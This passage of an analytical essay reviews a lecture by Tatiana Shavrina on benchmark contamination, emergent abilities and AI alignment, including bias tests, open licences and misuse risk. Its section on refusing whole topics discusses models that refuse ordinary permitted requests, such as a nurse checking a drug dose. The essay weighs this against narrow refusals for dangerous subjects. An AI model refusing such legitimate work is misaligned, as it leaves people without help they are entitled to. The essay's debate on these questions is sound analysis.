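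Her argument also blurs the difference between ordinary training material and leaked test answers. The translations in PaLM's data were ordinary training material. Their presence is a good reply to anyone who thinks PaLM's ability to translate came from nowhere, but it doesn't show that its translation scores were false.

Her other evidence is more mixed. She lists leaks that developers reported in their own models, including HellaSwag and MMLU for Llama 2 and two programming and reading tests for GPT-4. These reports are firmer evidence because the developers could search their own data. She also argues that stock phrases such as "I have 10 minutes left before the meeting" improve a model's answers because similar phrases were in its training text. This is plausible, but she gives no measurement on the slide. On the same slide, she writes that nothing is known about the effect of examples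 seen fewer than ten times, although Oren and colleagues had detected some test sets that appeared only twice in the training data and cited work in which a single copy barely changed scores.

### Can anyone state an emergent ability reliably?

Shavrina concludes that emergent properties "cannot be stated reliably" and adds that "everybody is training on tests (un)knowingly". For many models, nobody outside the company can check whether the training data included tests. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 models and found that the developers of only nine had published enough information for others to judge the overlap between training and test data.

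Later searches of public text support her suspicion. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7% of MMLU's questions and about a third of ARC's in DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web pages for training models. Newer tests leak too. That collection contained none of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, but a web crawl from early 2025 contained a tenth of it.

Contamination seems to raise scores somewhat, but not enough to account for what models can do. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found clear gains on ARC and HellaSwag and hardly any on MMLU. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found contamination in 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions and put the gain at 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the subject area. When its researchers rewrote 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, accuracy fell by 7 points on average,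 and by almost 20 in law and ethics. Some of that drop may be because the indirect versions are harder.

The same study repeated the masked-answer test on six models, and its combined measure flagged 72.5% of questions on average. The gap between 72.5% and 13.8% means that either text searches miss most leaks or the masked-answer test also picks up good guessing, and probably both are true. Researchers still use the methods that Shavrina described. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) applied both the shuffling test and the masked-answer test to 14 models to find ones that had not seen the benchmarks. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed hidden options far more often on older benchmarks than on newly written questions, as expected if the older ones had leaked.

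The dispute about sudden jumps is mostly about measurement, and contamination does not settle it. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that a jump can come from the choice of score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this argument with Wei's. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰. If p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 as models grow, that chance rises from 0.1% to 35%, so a chart of fully correct answers shows a jump even though the underlying skill improved smoothly.

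Researchers who defend emergence accept that this explains some of the jumps. But according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, other jumps remain even under smooth measures. Models trained from different random starting points can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without, even though the average over many runs rises gradually. Some studies also find that a model's internal workings reorganise when an ability appears. And for many purposes only the all-or-nothing score matters, since an account number with one wrong digit is useless.

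So Shavrina's conclusion is too broad. It holds well for the claim that a model can do something without being trained for it, because nobody can establish that without seeing the training data. Wei and colleagues' claim about size is easier to test. Researchers can train small and large models on the same text, then test them on questions written afterwards. New questions avoid most of the distortion that leaked questions could cause, since larger models memorise more.

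A mathematical result from November 2026 also limits what contamination can explain. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked mathematics and its main library, certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The problem had been open since 1859, so the model's training data could not have contained a proof, although the model had learned from a great deal of existing mathematics. The result also does not show that the ability appeared abruptly with size, which would require comparing smaller models trained in the same way.

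## What did she say about AI ethics and alignment?

In the last quarter of her lecture, Shavrina moves from what models can do to how people want them to behave. The lecture is her only known talk on AI ethics, and she has no known interviews on the subject.

Shavrina defines alignment as "methods and tools to align ML outputs with human values of any kind". She lists five fields that overlap with it: AI ethics, AI safety, robustness (how well a system handles unusual or hostile input), interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and explainability (giving users reasons they can understand). She doesn't specify the boundaries between these fields.

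A survey quoted in a presentation at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS defines alignment more conventionally, as making AI systems "behave in line with human intentions and values". Shavrina's definition leaves out intentions and covers only output. That suits a program that writes text, but not an agent, which can write polite reports while doing something its user never wanted. The words "of any kind" also make her definition neutral, so a model that a government has trained to repeat its slogans would count as aligned. Her complaints about alignment therefore depend on further views about whose values should count.

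The training methods she lists all start from preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Another method replaces the people with a language model. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and trains the language model to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

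### Measuring bias and moral judgement

Her list of tests includes ETHICS for moral judgement, HateCheck for recognising hate speech, WinoGender and WinoBias for gender bias, and CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet for stereotypes about social groups. HHH tests whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers.

StereoSet gives a model a context and three continuations. One fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one makes no sense. L is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a meaningful continuation above the meaningless one, and S is the percentage in which it ranks the stereotype above its opposite. The combined score is L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50. A model with L = 90 and S = 60 gets 72, and one that always ranks the stereotype higher gets 0. The ideal S is 50, but a model can also reach 50 by always ranking the stereotype higher for one group and always ranking it lower for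 another.

All these tests began in English. Shavrina also co-authored *TAPE* (2022), a set of Russian tests that includes moral judgement. MERA, the benchmark that followed Russian SuperGLUE, took over TAPE's ethics test. A model reads about someone's behaviour and answers whether it is right, good or ethical. The software then compares the answers with people's judgements on five criteria: virtue, law, morality, justice and utilitarianism.

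MERA (2024) published results for a ruGPT-3 model. The model's 15 ethics scores range from 0.029 to 0.065, on a scale where 0 means no relation to people's judgements and 1 means full agreement. On the Russian version of HHH, where a model chooses between two answers, it scored between 0.466 and 0.492, which is close to chance. But it also scored close to chance, at 0.498, on a two-choice test of cause and effect unrelated to ethics. The model was trained only to continue text and probably couldn't do the tests at all, so its ethics scores are weak evidence about its values.

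Shavrina's agenda also lists a "political compass problem". The slide's text is only a heading and a link to a paper. She may have discussed the problem aloud, but no opinion of hers is on record. The Political Compass Test asks respondents to agree or disagree with 62 statements, then places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

In the linked paper, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) are sceptical. They found that most earlier studies forced models to choose one of the test's options. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. Their answers also depended on how they were forced, how the statements were worded and whether they could write at length.

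*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless uses the test as a consistent basis for comparing many models, and cites evidence that different questionnaires find a bias in the same direction. This finding and Röttger and colleagues' result can both be true, because a model's average lean can be steady while single answers flip. Röttger and colleagues' result matters more to someone who wants to know what a model will write about a particular policy. Shen's university lecture *Value Alignment of LLM* (2026) includes a part on whether such measurements give stable results (reliability) and whether they measure what they are supposed to (validity).

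### Too few cultures

Shavrina makes four complaints about alignment as developers practise it, beginning with "undiversified value systems". She thinks the values developers teach models represent few cultures. She doesn't measure this, but an earlier slide shows how uneven training text can be. It lists languages by their share of the training data for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Hugging Face lists the BLOOM paper among hers. English makes up 30.3% of the data, Swahili 0.02% and Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, 0.00002%. Russian is not on the list. A language's share of the text is only a rough guide to a model's values, but a model can't learn much about a culture from almost no text.

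No culture has a single set of values, so someone has to choose. In Russia the state is an obvious candidate. Chetvergov, Sharafetdinov and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at an academy under the Russian president, presented a benchmark of sociopolitical knowledge and values in *SLAVA*. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* describes a draft AI law that may come into force in September 2027, and identifies the central issue as control over what users ask and what machines answer.

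Shen's lecture cites a 2025 paper in which Choi and colleagues found that models tuned to particular values were more prone to harmful behaviour than untuned ones.

These are good reasons to be careful about how to fix the problem, but they don't refute the complaint. The text of Shavrina's slides doesn't discuss Sber's role, the Russian AI ethics code or state influence on what models answer.

### Refusing whole topics

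She also complains that developers often teach models to avoid entire topics instead of giving the correct answer. In her view, they have replaced aligning values with "mitigating corporate risks". A model that won't discuss drug doses protects its maker from blame, but it can't help a nurse check a prescription.

Developers can reply that a model cannot verify who is asking. For a few subjects, such as making a nerve agent, one harmful answer could outweigh many useful ones, and a refusal protects the public as well as the company. This justifies narrow refusals but not the avoidance of whole topics, which is what she criticized. The distinction is still debated. In an exercise from the University of Edinburgh's *Security, Privacy & Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), students sort 10 to 15 topics by how much AI vendors care about them and how much they should.

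Shavrina had worked on an alternative to refusal. *RUSSE-2022*, which she wrote with Fenogenova and other colleagues, describes a contest in rewriting toxic Russian text as neutral text without changing its content. A chatbot with such a filter could stay on topic without the insult.

On politically sensitive questions, however, slanted answers may be a bigger problem than refusals. In *iva's shortform*, the forum user iva asked GigaChat 3, a model from Sber, 21 such questions about Russia. It refused two in English and three in Russian, and three of its Russian answers had a pro-Russian slant. Alibaba's Qwen3, tested in the same way on China, refused one question in English and two in Chinese, but 19 of its answers in each language favoured the Chinese Communist Party. This was a quick check, and another language model both wrote the questions and analysed the answers. Still, the gap between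 3 and 19 slanted answers is large, and counting refusals would not have revealed it.

### The right to change a model

Shavrina also objects that alignment violates software freedom as defined by Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. Under his definition, users may run a free program for any purpose, study and change it, and share copies of the original or their changed versions. She describes the user's position as "this is my LLM, my program".

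The complaint conflates two situations. People who use a model on a company's website never receive a copy of it, so they couldn't change it even if it had no alignment training. People who download a model can retrain it, so the remaining restriction for them is the licence. Her slides include one such public model, whose makers had set out to avoid refusals.

She names MIT and Apache 2.0, which allow almost any use, as the main open-source licences. She calls GPL v2 "also good"; it requires anyone who distributes a changed version to do so on the same terms. She then reproduces the conditions of a Responsible AI License (RAIL), a newer type that forbids particular uses. The 13 prohibitions include exploiting minors, impersonating people, giving medical advice, predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and publishing machine-written text without saying so.

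Such a licence conflicts with the freedom to run a program for any purpose, but Shavrina neither recommends nor criticises it on the slide. She has worked on both BLOOM, which was released under a RAIL, and mGPT, which was released under a permissive licence. A weakness of RAIL is that a swindler will ignore its clause on impersonation. It mostly restrains people who respect licences, such as a hospital whose lawyers will notice the clause on medical advice.

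The most serious objection to unrestricted modification is the danger to other people. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close an abuser's account or withdraw the model, but it can't recall the weights (the model's parameters) once people have downloaded them. Defenders of free software would answer that the law should punish misuse rather than restrict the tool. That is reasonable for spam or defamation, but much less reasonable for a weapon that could kill thousands of people before any trial. Testing is needed to determine how much a given model adds to what an attacker could already do. Shavrina's position is easy to defend for a model as weak as ruGPT-3, but the case for restrictions gets stronger as models improve.

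### Unaligned models for research

She also argues that to design good alignment, researchers need to start with a model that can follow instructions but has not been aligned. If the developer has already trained it to refuse or hedge, an outsider can't easily separate the effect of a new method from the effect of that training. The model has to be able to follow instructions because one that scores at chance on nearly everything, as ruGPT-3 did, gives researchers very little behaviour to improve. She points out that proprietary models held the top places in Chatbot Arena, a ranking by user votes, so researchers couldn't use the best systems for this kind of work.

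The danger of misuse is greatest here, because attackers can use a capable model without refusals as easily as researchers can. A company could instead let vetted researchers work with the unaligned model on its own servers. That would meet much of the need she describes, but the company would choose who gets to examine its model.

Open weights clearly benefit outsiders. iva could run the GigaChat 3 preview without going through Sber's service, and developers in Kazakhstan have built a national model on Meta's open-weight Llama. But *Large and sometimes Oppressive Language Models (LOLs)* argues that authoritarian countries also use models like Llama to build their own with a layer of censorship, and gives China's DeepSeek and Russia's YandexGPT as examples of censored models. This is a weaker objection to open weights than misuse, since a state with enough money can train a censored model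 from scratch.

### Jobs and catastrophic misuse

When Shavrina discusses jobs and catastrophic risk, she mostly summarises OpenAI's work. Her figures on jobs come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper on the American labour market. About 80% of workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected by language models, and around 19% could have at least half affected. Higher-paid jobs are potentially more exposed. A task counts as exposed if a model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. The figures describe what the technology could speed up and don't predict job losses. Shavrina repeats the paper's summary almost word for word and adds no forecast.

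Under "X risks" (existential risks), she covers the malicious use of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. She gives three steps from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: track the level of catastrophic risk through evaluations, look for dangers nobody has thought of, and set safety baselines. In the 2023 version she cites, OpenAI rated models from low to critical in four areas and would release only those that still rated medium or lower after safeguards were added. On this topic, her agenda mentions o1, a model OpenAI had rated medium risk for weapons made with such materials.

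She doesn't say how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, or whether the three steps would be enough. Her reading list includes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Yoshua Bengio's essay on how rogue AI might arise, but listing them doesn't mean she endorses them. In the slides, she also doesn't connect these risks with her case for open models. OpenAI's ratings take into account safeguards that the company controls, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove many such safeguards.

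### Her three remedies

Shavrina ends by relating both alignment and emergent abilities to how developers handle data. She asks whether they have added something they didn't know about, and how they can make the data representative and safe. She proposes three things that would help: transparent data; open models, code and licences; and "metaresearch" on generalisation, safety and limitations.

Transparent data would let outsiders measure how much of a model's training text came from each language or culture and check it for leaked test questions, but it wouldn't add the missing text. Publishing a training set can also expose personal information and invite copyright claims. Shavrina lists copyright on her agenda, but the text of her slides doesn't mention it again.

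Open models and licences would address her complaints about software freedom and research. She sets no limit on what developers should release, although her slides on weapons suggest there should be one. The research she calls for could help set that limit if developers tested a model for dangerous abilities, with its safeguards removed, before deciding whether to publish the weights. If the model had such abilities, they would have to choose between openness and safety, and she doesn't say which should come first.
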